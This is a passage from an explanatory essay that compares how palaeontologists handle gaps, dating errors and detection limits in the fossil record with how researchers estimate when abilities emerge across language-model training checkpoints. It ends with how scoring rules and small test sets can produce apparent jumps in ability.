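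They tested the second cause with two simulations. In the first, the chance of finding a species was constant through the core, and species disappeared gradually, as Signor and Lipps had described. In the second, the number of shells per sample varied as it did in the real cores. Species still had no environmental preferences, but they always disappeared in steps. The second simulation predicted many of the clusters in the two inland cores but failed in the two cores nearer the sea, where the change in environment must have mattered more.

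Standard statistical methods gave the wrong answer on these cores. In three of the four cores, a test wrongly rejected the hypothesis that all the species died out at the same time, with *p*-values below 0.001. A method that estimates the number of extinction pulses favoured more than one. For species with at least four finds in a core, 95% Strauss-Sadler confidence intervals should have reached the top about 95% of the time, but they fell short for 44% of species in the best core and 79% in the worst. Letting the chance of a find vary with the environment cut these figures to 0% and 23%, but in a third core the intervals still fell short for 52% of species.

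Plotting how common each species is against the level of its last find also suggested two extinctions in the Po Plain. Witts and colleagues used essentially the same method on Seymour Island, so their method can fail badly. The Antarctic result is more reliable because the rock there is much more uniform and the disappearances at the boundary don't coincide with a major change in environment. As another example of how much uniformity matters, Nawrot and colleagues cite Meldahl, who had earlier run the same thought experiment on 70-centimetre cores from a tidal channel in the Gulf of California. Those cores recorded a single environment, and the last finds in them did thin out gradually.

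More digging just below a supposed extinction won't necessarily fix the problem, because a species will be absent if the environment it needs has moved away. Comparing several places works better. When Nawrot and colleagues pooled their cores, the last finds of 30 of the 64 species shared between cores moved up into a younger unit. Even so, 56% of all the species did not extend beyond the condensed interval. The cores span only 35 kilometres, and none reached far enough offshore.

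### Local rocks and worldwide counts

Marshall and colleagues write that the incompleteness of the record over time is "unlikely to create spurious extinction peaks". They are discussing the Signor-Lipps effect in worldwide lists of marine groups, sorted by stage. In these lists, smearing moves disappearances from a real peak into earlier stages, which lowers the peak. Their claim doesn't contradict the Po Plain study, because Nawrot and colleagues are describing individual places, where the environment and the number of shells change from one layer to the next.

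Marshall and colleagues largely agree with Nawrot's group about individual places. They note that a single extinction can show up as two peaks in local rocks. For every mass extinction except the one at the end of the Cretaceous, the last fossils cluster at levels where sea level or the environment changed. Those extinctions therefore probably took longer than a direct reading of the local fossils suggests, perhaps by tens or hundreds of thousands of years. This distortion is the reverse of the Signor-Lipps effect, and both can affect the record of the same extinction.

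There is some evidence that the largest peaks in worldwide counts are real. Two research groups corrected for missing fossils using different methods and databases, and both found the same five largest extinctions after the early Ordovician. The corrected peaks were sharper than the originals, as expected if smearing had blurred them. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that both corrections could share a bias that nobody has yet removed.

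Smaller peaks are harder to judge. Extinction rates are high in the last two stages of the Permian, and for a long time it was unclear whether the earlier rise was a separate event or the end-Permian extinction smeared backwards by gaps in the fossil record. When researchers divided the stages more finely, two distinct peaks appeared. But the earlier one is barely visible after correction for missing fossils, and a much more finely dated analysis of Chinese fossils doesn't show it. So smearing can make extinction rates before a real peak look higher than they were, though it may not create a peak by itself.

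### When a gap turns a trend into a step

Gaps in the fossil record also affect how evolution within a lineage looks, and palaeontologists have argued about this since Darwin. If species change gradually, the rocks should contain long series of intermediate forms, and Darwin admitted that they mostly don't. He argued in *On the Imperfection of the Geological Record*, a chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), that the record is extremely imperfect, and that the intermediates lived but few left fossils that anyone has found.

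Eldredge and Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972) that "many breaks in the fossil record are real". In their view, a species changes little for most of its existence, and new species split off rapidly in small populations isolated at the edge of the range. Once such a species spreads, it appears fully formed in most places. Even a complete set of rocks would lack the intermediates if it came from outside the area where the new species arose.

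Eldredge and Gould also objected that Darwin's explanation had become almost impossible to disprove, because palaeontologists could attribute any break to missing rock. They cited a study of fossil snails that explained a sudden change by a pause in sedimentation but offered no evidence from the rocks for one. It would help to know what kind of gap can produce a false break and how large the gap has to be.

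In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) examined this with simulations, starting with the growth of two carbonate platforms, which are thick bodies of limestone that corals, algae and other organisms build in shallow tropical seas. When sea level falls, the top of a platform stops growing, which leaves a gap in the rock called a hiatus. On platform A, sea level rose and fell slowly, leaving two long hiatuses. On platform B, sea level followed its real history over the past 2.58 million years, and the faster swings left many short hiatuses. Averaged across each platform, rock recorded 54% of the time on A and 46% on B, but the longest hiatus was almost four times as long on A as on B.

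They then simulated lineages and sampled each one at every metre of rock. The average value of some trait, such as shell length, followed one of three patterns. In stasis it fluctuated around a fixed value, in a random walk it wandered with no preferred direction, and in a directional trend it followed

trait(*t*) = 5*t* + *B*(*t*),

where *t* is time in millions of years and *B*(*t*) is a random walk whose typical size after time *t* is √*t*.

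In this model, a gap of 500,000 years hides an average change of 2.5 units, give or take 0.7. Individuals within one sample vary by only about 0.3 units, so the fossils above the gap look very different from those below it. A gap of 10,000 years hides an average change of 0.05 units, which is too small to notice. Fifty such gaps remove as much time as the long one but divide the missing change into fifty small pieces.

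Hohmann and colleagues found the same thing in simulated rocks. They compared a site on platform A with one on platform B where the share of time recorded differed by just 2%. Directional lineages showed large jumps on A, but on B they looked much as they had in the original simulation. The length of the longest hiatus distorted the lineages far more than the total missing time did. Lineages in stasis looked the same everywhere because they had not changed while the rock was missing. For random walks, the effect depended on how far the trait happened to wander during a long hiatus.

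Hohmann and colleagues judged these distortions by eye. When they applied a standard statistical test, it usually still identified the right pattern. The test compares stasis, a random walk and a directional trend, and on both platforms it strongly supported the trend when that was correct. But none of these includes sudden jumps, so the test couldn't have identified a punctuated pattern even if that fitted the fossils best.

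The simulated platforms were also more complete than most real ones. The simulation left out most erosion, which would lengthen the gaps and merge some of them. Published estimates of the share of time recorded in real rock sequences range from 3% to 30%.

These results partly support Darwin, since a long gap can make a steady trend look like a sudden change. They don't explain everything that Eldredge and Gould described, because a steady trend with one gap still slopes before and after the jump, while punctuated equilibria predicts little change on either side. Small samples might account for the flat parts. Hohmann and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Hannisdal in which lineages with few specimens per sample looked static regardless of how they were evolving. A record with few specimens and a long gap could therefore show both the flat parts and the jump, even if the lineage had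 changed steadily.

### When the dates are wrong

An error in dating can change the apparent pace of evolution even where no fossils are missing. The best-known example involves *Globorotalia tumida*, a species of planktonic foraminifera, which are single-celled organisms that drift in the open ocean and leave enormous numbers of shells on the sea floor. *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia* (2018) calls such deep-sea records ideal for studying evolution, because the shells preserve well, erosion is usually low and sediment can build up almost without interruption.

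In *Evidence for punctuated gradualism in the Late Neogene Globorotalia tumida lineage*, Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann (1983) followed this lineage through 10 million years of Indian Ocean sediment. They measured shell shape in samples taken 5,000 to 15,000 years apart around the main change and about 200,000 years apart elsewhere. The ancestor, *G. plesiotumida*, hardly changed between 10.4 and 5.6 million years ago. Over about 600,000 years it then turned into *G. tumida*, which has changed little since.

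They argued that this fitted neither side of the debate. The change was too uneven for gradualism, but the lineage did not split, and the transition was too slow for punctuated equilibria. By the definition they used, a punctuated transition should have taken less than 1% of the new species' lifetime, or about 50,000 years. They called the pattern "punctuated gradualism" and suggested that it might be common.

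They had dated the sequence by assuming that sediment accumulated without a break and at a constant rate over most of it. MacLeod (1991), in *Punctuated anagenesis and the importance of stratigraphy to paleobiology*, checked this against the first and last appearances of 41 kinds of microfossil. Sediment built up at only 1.88 centimetres per thousand years between 6.5 and 4.3 million years ago, a period that includes the transition, and at 3.97 centimetres per thousand years over the next 1.5 million years. Above these layers was a gap, or an extremely condensed layer, representing at least 800,000 years.

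A metre of sediment represents about 53,000 years at the slower rate and about 25,000 at the faster one. Anyone who assumes the same rate for both will think that a lineage evolved about twice as fast in the slowly deposited sediment, even if its pace never changed. MacLeod's new dates reversed some of the earlier findings about how unusual the transition was. According to Hohmann and colleagues, the apparent burst disappeared and the change looked gradual.

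*Evidence for abrupt speciation in a classic case of gradual evolution* (2009), by Hull and Norris, reports a third species that earlier studies had missed. This species differed from *G. plesiotumida* in shape and in the direction its shell coiled, and it dominated this group of plankton for 414,000 years just before *G. tumida* appeared. The first population of *G. tumida* then evolved within 44,000 years, apparently after the lineage had split. If Hull and Norris are right, the transition comes close to the original definition of punctuated equilibria. MacLeod's correction could still be right about the sediment, but better dates don't help if the fossils at one level belong to two species.

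Gould considered *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (small colonial animals that live in water), the most persuasive case of punctuated equilibria ever documented, but this case has also been challenged. The University of Oslo reports that Kjetil Lysne Voje and colleagues found methodological problems in the original work and, after allowing for them, found no evidence of punctuated evolution in the same data.

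Hohmann and colleagues suggest that one way to recognise false jumps is to check whether they coincide with a hiatus or slow sedimentation. MacLeod had noticed that the pace of evolution often changes when the ocean environment changes, and thought that changes in sedimentation might explain part of the link. However, a changing environment can also speed up evolution directly, so a jump at a hiatus may still be real.

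A jump that occurs at the same time in many places is harder to attribute to missing rock. In *Flipping plankton*, Wade, Pearson and colleagues (2026) review cases from the past 56 million years in which planktonic foraminifera switched the direction their shells coil. The switches took thousands of years or less and happened across different ocean basins. Wade and colleagues consider this far too fast for the trait to have evolved gradually. They suggest that in many cases one population replaced another that looked almost the same. If so, the change in the fossils really was sudden, even though no lineage evolved that quickly.

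## Estimating when an ability began from a set of checkpoints

Most of the terms in palaeontologists' confidence intervals have a direct counterpart in a training run. The first successful test, for example, corresponds to a lineage's oldest fossil. Nobody seems to have published a study applying these intervals to checkpoints, although a few researchers have borrowed related methods from medical statistics.

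| Fossil record | Training record |
|---|---|
| Time | Training steps or tokens |
| Origin of a lineage | Onset of an ability |
| Oldest known fossil | First detection |
| Recovery potential | Detection probability |
| Hiatus | Long checkpoint gap |
| Searched rock with no fossil of the group | Recorded failure on a test |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. A layer without fossils may only mean that none survived there, but a developer who tests a checkpoint gets a result whether or not the model has the ability, and can work out how likely the test was to detect the ability if it was present.

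### Bracketing the onset

Suppose a model fails a test at step 40,000 and passes it at step 41,000. If the test is reliable and the model doesn't lose the ability once it has it, the onset lies between those two steps. Statisticians call this interval censoring, which means they know an event happened between two observations but not exactly when. *Gone with the Record* (2022) gives a medical example. A patient visits a clinic at months 0, 2, 5 and 9. If a blood marker is negative at month 2 and positive at month 5, it changed between those visits, though the doctor only found out at month 5. If it is still negative at month 9, the change comes later or never. Likewise, a model that still fails at its last checkpoint would gain the ability later or never.

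The midpoint of the bracket is wrong by at most half the gap between checkpoints. If the onset is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, the midpoint is off by a quarter of the gap on average, and the first detection is late by half the gap on average. For most of a Pythia run, where checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, these average errors are 250 and 500 steps.

Baherwani and colleagues, who used midpoints, found each bracket by binary search. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search relies on the model never losing the ability, which they assumed and then checked on their runs. If an ability came and went, the search would still end at a failure followed by a success, but the ability might have first appeared earlier.

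A midpoint is good enough for describing one run, but using it in later analysis discards the uncertainty. Fu and Simonoff (2017), in *Survival Trees for Interval-Censored Survival data*, developed a method for finding which characteristics affect when an event happens. In their simulations, the method worked better with the whole interval than with its midpoint or one of its ends. They also applied it to real data on the age at which teeth emerge, which is much the same problem as estimating when an ability began from checkpoints.

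Some studies of training report the gap between the last check below the success criterion and the first that met it. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, recorded this gap for small networks trained to combine facts that they had learned separately. In one experiment the median gap ranged from 58.5 to 943 epochs (passes through the training data), depending on the number of layers. Rydel counted a theoretical prediction as accurate if it missed the first success by no more than that network's gap. At least 95% of the predictions passed, but, as Rydel notes, this can't show that the predicted and true times coincide exactly.

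Other studies date an ability to the first checkpoint that scores above a threshold. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this for 91 tasks, with about 20 checkpoints per model over up to a trillion tokens. With so few possible dates, many tasks have to share one. They tested whether tasks that combine simpler skills appear after those skills, and found the expected order in 54 of 76 cases, counting ties as in order. If a combined task came first and its component followed before the next checkpoint, the two would tie and the reversal would be missed. With reliable tests, wide spacing can hide reversals but can't create them, so 54 may be too high.

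They also recorded tasks that a model never learned as appearing at 1,001 billion tokens, just past the end of a trillion-token run. This is reasonable for ranking tasks, since any task not yet learned must come after those that were. Including that number in an average would be misleading, because nobody knows whether the model would have learned the task soon afterwards with more training or not at all.

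### Combining several runs

Runs that differ only in their seed can reach the same ability at different times, so a researcher may want to estimate the distribution of onsets and not just one date. The distribution is harder to estimate when the brackets around the onsets differ in length. The following example uses five invented runs, some tested at more closely spaced checkpoints than others.

| Run | Last failure | First success |
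|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| C | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| D | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| E | 50,000 | none by the end of training |

The standard tool is the Turnbull estimator, which Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the distribution of onsets that makes the observed brackets most probable. It first identifies the stretches of training that can be assigned any probability. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) explains that each stretch starts at the left end of a bracket and stops at the right end of the same or another bracket, with no other endpoint in between. Here the stretches are 20,000 to 30,000, 30,000 to 40,000, and everything after 50,000.

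If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of onsets in those stretches, the probability of the five brackets is

*a* × *a* × *b* × (*a* + *b*) × *c*,

with one factor for each run. Run D contributes *a* + *b* because its onset could be in either of two stretches. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) maximises this kind of expression by repeated reassignment. Start with equal shares. Runs A and B then count fully towards 20,000–30,000, run C towards 30,000–40,000 and run E towards the period after 50,000, while run D counts half towards each of the stretches it covers. Dividing the totals by five gives new shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. On the next round run D splits in the ratio 5 to 3, which gives 52.5%, 27.5% and 20%. The shares settle at 53.3%, 26.7% and 20%, with two thirds of run D in the earlier stretch because the better-dated runs divide that way.

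The median onset therefore falls between steps 20,000 and 30,000, but the estimator can't locate it more precisely because no run was tested between those steps. The estimator also doesn't assign run E a date, which is an advantage over averaging the midpoints. Leaving run E out of that average gives 28,750 but excludes a run that was slow or never learned. Entering it at step 50,000 gives 33,000, which would change if training had gone on longer.

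*Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) describes the same difficulty in measuring how long an optimiser takes to leave a given region. It uses a restricted mean, which counts a run that never leaves as lasting for the whole observation window. If no run in a group leaves, the group's mean equals the length of the window, so any comparison with that group depends on when the researchers stopped observing. The same problem would affect a comparison between the average onset of a skill in a large model and that in a small model that never learned it.

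When every run has the same checkpoints, as with Pythia's seeds, the Turnbull estimate is the fraction of runs that first succeed in each gap. The full method helps only when the brackets overlap, and it can't make up for a small number of runs. One failure among five runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate from 0.5% to 72%.

### How narrow was the rise?

Checkpoints limit the transition width in one direction only. Suppose that accuracy on some task follows

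accuracy(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(*t* − 60,500)/200)).

The odds of a correct answer triple every 200 steps, so accuracy goes from 10% at step 60,100 to 90% at step 60,900, a transition width of 800 steps.

| Step | Tested every 1,000 steps | Tested every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 6% | 6% |
| 60,100 | | 10% |
| 60,200 | | 16% |
| 60,300 | | 25% |
| 60,400 | | 37% |
| 60,500 | | 50% |
| 60,600 | | 63% |
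| 60,700 | | 75% |
| 60,800 | | 84% |
| 60,900 | | 90% |
| 61,000 | 94% | 94% |

With tests every 1,000 steps, accuracy rises from 6% at one checkpoint to 94% at the next. If accuracy didn't fall back in between, the rise from 10% to 90% took fewer than 1,000 steps. Setting a lower limit on how long the rise took requires an assumption about the shape of the curve.

With tests every 100 steps, accuracy first reaches 10% at step 60,100 and 90% at step 60,900. Each date could be late by almost 100 steps, so the width is between 700 and 900 steps. In general, the difference between the two dates is within one gap between tests of the true width.

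How sudden the rise looks in the sparse record also depends on where the checkpoints happen to fall. If the same curve had its middle at step 61,000, the 1,000-step record would show 0.4%, 50% and 99.6%. The rise would then appear to have an intermediate stage, although the ability developed at the same speed.

Fitting a curve can extract more from the scores. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) studied grokking, in which a network masters its training examples long before it can answer new ones. They fitted an S-shaped curve called the error function to accuracy on new examples, with one parameter for the time of the jump and another for its steepness. They also compared this steepness with that of the earlier jump in training accuracy, which accounts for some tasks being slower to learn overall. They consider it an advantage of fitting that a poor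 fit would show that the assumed shape is wrong.

A sparse record doesn't allow this check, because a two-parameter curve can match two scores whatever shape one assumes. From the 6% and 94% above, a logistic curve gives the correct width of 800 steps and an error function gives about 825. From the shifted record, the error function gives about 970, because the fit relies on scores far out in the tails. Small tests add more uncertainty. A score of 6 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 2% to 13%, and if the upper score is off by a similar amount, the fitted width could be from about 580 to 1,130 steps.

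The smallest possible gap between checkpoints is a single training step. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) tested five existing models at every step of further training on sentences where the correct word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" and "guilt". In some sentences, the change in the measure of the model's preference between the two words was concentrated in one step. The paper attributes these jumps to the softmax, the function that converts a model's internal scores into probabilities, because they persisted when the model's representations of the words were frozen. The study covers only ten hand-picked sentences, but it shows that a change can still appear sudden when a model is tested at every step.

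Researchers also disagree about which point on a curve to call the onset. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) mentions earlier work that used the steepest point or the first crossing of a threshold, but it fits three straight lines and uses the bend between the first two. On the 800-step curve, the steepest point is at step 60,500 and the bend is near step 60,000. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) instead uses change-point detection, which looks for the checkpoint where the statistical behaviour of a score shifts. This method can only pick a saved checkpoint, so its estimate is no more precise than the gap between checkpoints allows.

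The choice of score can affect the estimated onset even more. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the log-probability of the right answer reached the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was usually between 0 and 15%. Two onset dates are comparable only if they are based on the same score and the same definition of onset.

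### Linear and logarithmic step axes

The same rise can look steep or gentle depending on the scale of the horizontal axis. A linear axis gives every step the same width, while a logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width, so steps 100 to 1,000 take up as much room as steps 10,000 to 100,000. The table shows how much of each axis an 800-step rise covers in a run of 143,000 steps, with the logarithmic axis starting at step 1.

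| Rise from 10% to 90% | Share of linear axis | Share of logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 600 to 1,400 | 0.56% | 7.1% |
| Steps 60,100 to 60,900 | 0.56% | 0.11% |

Both rises look almost vertical on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the early rise has a visible slope, while the late one looks five times steeper than it does on the linear axis. In a run of *T* steps, a narrow rise looks equally steep on both axes if it occurs at step *T*/ln *T*, which is about step 12,000 here. The logarithmic axis makes earlier rises look flatter and later ones look steeper.

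In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) note that earlier studies reported sudden transitions only on logarithmic scales. They look for one on a linear axis to show that the effect doesn't come from rescaling. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's text and found a change in its vocabulary when it began to produce coherent words. But they also report that the change happened early in training, and a linear axis makes early changes look sharper, which weakens their argument. Stating the width of the rise in steps, along with the step at which it began, avoids this problem.

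Even a linear step axis doesn't measure learning evenly, because a training step can change the parameters a lot or a little, just as a metre of sediment can represent a long or a short time. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) tested whether this could explain an abrupt change in language models that were learning syntax. It replaced training steps with the size of the parameters, their distance from their starting values, and the total distance they had travelled. The change remained abrupt on every axis, whereas the *Globorotalia* burst disappeared after MacLeod's redating.

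Checkpoint number is a riskier axis because it gives every gap the same width. Suppose accuracy rises steadily by one percentage point every 1,000 steps, and someone tests at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 70,000. The gains between tests are 10, 10, 30 and 10 points, so a plot by checkpoint number shows a jump in the middle even though the rise was steady. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) finds the steepest improvement by checkpoint number without weighting for spacing, so its dates could be wrong in this way wherever the spacing is uneven. Dividing each gain by the number of steps between the two tests corrects the error.

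### Abilities that a test misses

A bracket is only as good as the failure at its lower end. If a model answers a fraction *p* of questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains *n* independent questions, the chance that it gets all of them wrong is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

This is the same calculation as the chance of missing a rare species in *n* rock samples.

| True success rate | 20 questions | 100 questions | 300 questions | 3,000 questions |
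|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% | 5% |

If a model's success rate *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* questions to bring the chance of getting none right down to 5%. A score of zero out of 300 therefore rules out a success rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence, but is weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. It is better to report a failure with a threshold, by saying that the model had not reached 1% by that step.

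A larger test detects an ability earlier, and the shift is greater when the ability grows slowly. At the start of a logistic rise, the success rate grows by a constant factor per step, so asking ten times as many questions brings the first correct answer forward by about half the transition width. For the 800-step rise, that is about 420 steps, which is less than one gap between Pythia checkpoints. For a rise ten times wider, it is about 4,200 steps, so a larger test would make a visible difference.

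The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If 300 questions are variations on ten templates and the model handles each template either well or not at all, the test may be little more informative than one with ten questions. A model with a 1% success rate has a 90% chance of failing all ten. Baherwani and colleagues found that even different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different steps in the same run, a variation that repeating one question would miss. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy before it learns to recognise every situation that calls for copying.

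False positives add up over a training run. If a test wrongly finds an ability 5% of the time, and a developer runs it independently at 40 checkpoints before the true onset, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* guards against this by requiring a score to stay above its threshold for at least three checkpoints in a row. In the example, that rule cuts the chance of a false onset to below 0.5%, but it also discards an ability that appears only briefly.

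### The fossil formula and a recorded failure

Take another invented run, with a test every 2,000 steps. The model fails at step 58,000 and passes every test from 60,000 to 74,000. A palaeontologist who saw only the successes could treat them as eight fossil horizons spanning 14,000 steps. The Strauss-Sadler formula would then give

*r* = 0.05^(−1/7) − 1 = 0.534,

and 0.534 × 14,000 is about 7,500 steps. The 95% limit for the onset would be near step 52,500. The failure gives a limit of 58,000 if the test is reliable, which leaves only 2,000 steps before the first success. The Strauss-Sadler formula can't use the failure because it takes only finds as input.

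The formula also assumes that finds occur at random, but a researcher chose these test times. If the researcher adds tests every 100 steps between 60,000 and 74,000, and the model passes them all, the formula counts 141 finds and moves the limit to about step 59,700. The added tests give no new information about the period before step 60,000, and the true onset could still be at step 58,100. If the researcher had tested only at steps 60,000 and 74,000, the formula would put the limit 266,000 steps before the first success, long before training began. In both cases, the limit reflects how often the researcher tested after the ability had appeared.

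When a test is unreliable, one failure is weak evidence that the ability is absent. If the test detects the ability at only half the checkpoints where it is present, a single failure is as likely as a success even after the onset, and it takes five consecutive failures to bring the probability below 5%. The run's successes help to judge the test's reliability. After its first success, the model passed all seven remaining tests, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the detection probability were under 65%. At 65%, three consecutive failures have a probability of about 4%. So if the model also failed at steps 54,000 and 56,000, step 54,000 would be a cautious lower limit for the onset, still later than the Strauss-Sadler lower limit.

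That calculation treats the misses as independent, which may be wrong. The same flawed instruction in a prompt could cause every miss, just as one kind of rock that preserves fossils poorly can leave a group of animals out of the fossil record for millions of years. The calculation also assumes that the ability is as easy to detect just after it begins as it is later.

### Detection that improves after the onset

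Most abilities are harder to detect when they are new. On a rise 8,000 steps wide, the success rate is 1% about 8,400 steps before the midpoint, so a model at that point would probably answer at most one question correctly on a 100-question test. The failures closest to the first success therefore come from the period when the test is least likely to detect the ability, just as the chance of finding a fossil tends to be lowest near the origin of its group.

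The conditions for detecting something can also change at the point where it is first detected. Sansom and colleagues report that osteostracans and galeaspids, two groups of extinct fish, first appear in every locality where the sea became shallower and suitable rocks began to form. The first fossils may therefore date the change in the rocks rather than the origin of the fish. Similarly, if the developer changed the prompt or added solved examples at the checkpoint where an ability was first detected, the result may reflect that change rather than a new ability.

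If the developer saved the weights, they can find out whether the ability was already present by running the new test on the old checkpoint. If the model passes there too, the ability was present and the old test missed it. The developer can put hundreds of new questions to the model exactly as it was at step 58,000, whereas fossil collectors who return to a cliff, as Sadler did on Seymour Island, can find only the fossils that formed there.

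Unsaved weights are harder to recover, but it is sometimes possible. Rydel retrained 200 simulated cases at each of three network depths from their original seeds and tested them more often. The scores exactly matched the stored ones at every original test, so the extra tests filled gaps in the record of the same runs. An exact replay is much easier with small networks than with a large model trained across many processors, where small differences in the order of arithmetic can slightly change the run.

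### Abilities that lapse and return

Unlike an extinct lineage, an ability that a model has lost can return. When Rydel gave trained networks one new fact that linked two sets of old ones, 468 of 600 networks got at least one old fact wrong at some later test. All but one of these recovered fully by the end. Rydel points out that even with the denser schedule, losses could occur between tests and go undetected.

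Sometimes the loss is lasting. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that learned to answer from examples in its prompt and later stopped doing so, as it shifted to another strategy that relied partly on its stored knowledge. Testing the network only at the end of that run would suggest that the ability had never appeared.

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern for individual questions during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training. Models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last. Some of this could be chance rather than a change in ability. If a model has a constant 50% chance of answering a question correctly, over eight checkpoints it will be right at least once and wrong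 at the last almost half the time.

When lapses are possible, a failure at one checkpoint no longer rules out an earlier onset. In the run above, the model could have had the ability at step 50,000, lost it by step 58,000 and regained it by step 60,000. The bracket from 58,000 to 60,000 would then contain only the latest onset. Binary search is therefore the wrong way to find when a model could first have done something dangerous, because that requires the earliest onset. The date when the ability became dependable is the start of the last unbroken series of successes.

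### Long gaps and false bursts

Hohmann and colleagues found that one long gap in the rock record does more harm than many short ones, and the same is true of gaps between checkpoints. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints from a run of 100,000 steps. If the tests are evenly spaced and reliable, and the onset is equally likely at any step, the first detection is 2,500 steps late on average. If one gap is 50,000 steps long and the other tests share the remaining half of the run equally, the average delay is about 13,000 steps. A longer gap is more likely to contain the onset and also delays detection more when it does, so each gap's contribution to the average delay grows with the square of its length.

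A long gap between tests can also create a false burst of new abilities, like the false pulses in the Po Plain cores. Suppose a model gains one new ability every 2,000 steps, and a developer tests for all of them every 2,000 steps except between steps 40,000 and 60,000. Ten abilities will appear together at step 60,000. A burst across many unrelated skills is suspect if it comes right after an unusually long gap, and testing any saved checkpoints from inside the gap would help show whether the abilities began at different times.

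Differences in detection can also make abilities that began together seem to begin at different times, which is the Signor-Lipps effect in reverse. Suppose two abilities follow the same rise, 8,000 steps wide, but one is tested with 1,000 questions and the other with 20. The larger test has a 50% chance of at least one correct answer about 13,200 steps before the midpoint, and the smaller test about 6,100 steps before it. The abilities would seem to begin about 7,000 steps apart, or seven Pythia checkpoints, and someone might conclude that the model needed the first to learn the second.

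## How scoring rules and small test sets produce apparent jumps

More checkpoints can't reveal gradual progress that the scoring rule hides. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that scoring rules explained the apparent jumps in many of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The argument begins with the loss on each token of an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that it falls smoothly as models grow, for example along the power law

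loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^(−*a*),

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and *a* are positive constants. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the probability *p* of the right token then rises smoothly towards 1. Suppose a correct answer needs *L* right tokens, and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives no credit unless every token is right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, then

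accuracy = *p*^*L*.

The table applies this to an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | All five right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but exact match gains 5 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last. The effect is larger for longer answers. For a 20-token answer, exact match is about 1% when *p* is 80%, 12% when it is 90% and 82% when it is 99%.

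Under the power law, a model needs *L*^(1/*a*) times as many parameters to score as well on *L* tokens as on one. If *a* is 0.5, for example, a five-token answer requires 25 times as many parameters. On the logarithmic size axis that researchers normally use, the curve for a long answer is therefore just as steep as the one-token curve, but further to the right. It looks more sudden because the sizes researchers test include its flat beginning.

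Multiple-choice tests use a different rule, which gives credit if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising the right option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. A benchmark averages over many questions, so its average score jumps only if many of them cross that threshold at about the same model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues name three factors that together can account for an apparent jump: a scoring rule like these, a test with too few questions to register a small model's rare successes, and too few large models, so that the steep part of the curve can fall between two of them.

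### A smooth average loss can hide a jump on one task

Much of the evidence that loss falls smoothly comes from the average loss over a large body of text, and a single task may contribute very little to that average. If one token in 10,000 belongs to a task, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 3 to 1, the average falls by 0.0002. That change is too small to notice on a loss curve, so the first premise, that loss falls smoothly, needs to be checked for each task.

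Jason Wei's blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* describes a task where the jump remains under a smoother measure. When models had to convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, the loss on the right answer had a large kink, with no sign of it in the smaller models' results. On some other tasks, partial-credit scores rose sharply at the same model size as exact-match scores.

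Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) produced a jump under controlled conditions in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and then asked the models for those facts. The table shows the accuracy of 70-million-parameter models after 32 billion tokens of training, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would score about 0.4%.

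| Biographies' share of the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When Gu and colleagues instead fixed the share and varied the model's size, accuracy stayed near zero in small models and then rose rapidly to above 60%. The transitions also appeared in the loss on text held back from training, so exact-match scoring can't be the cause. More training didn't remove them. At a 20% share, a small model trained 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, still scored near zero.

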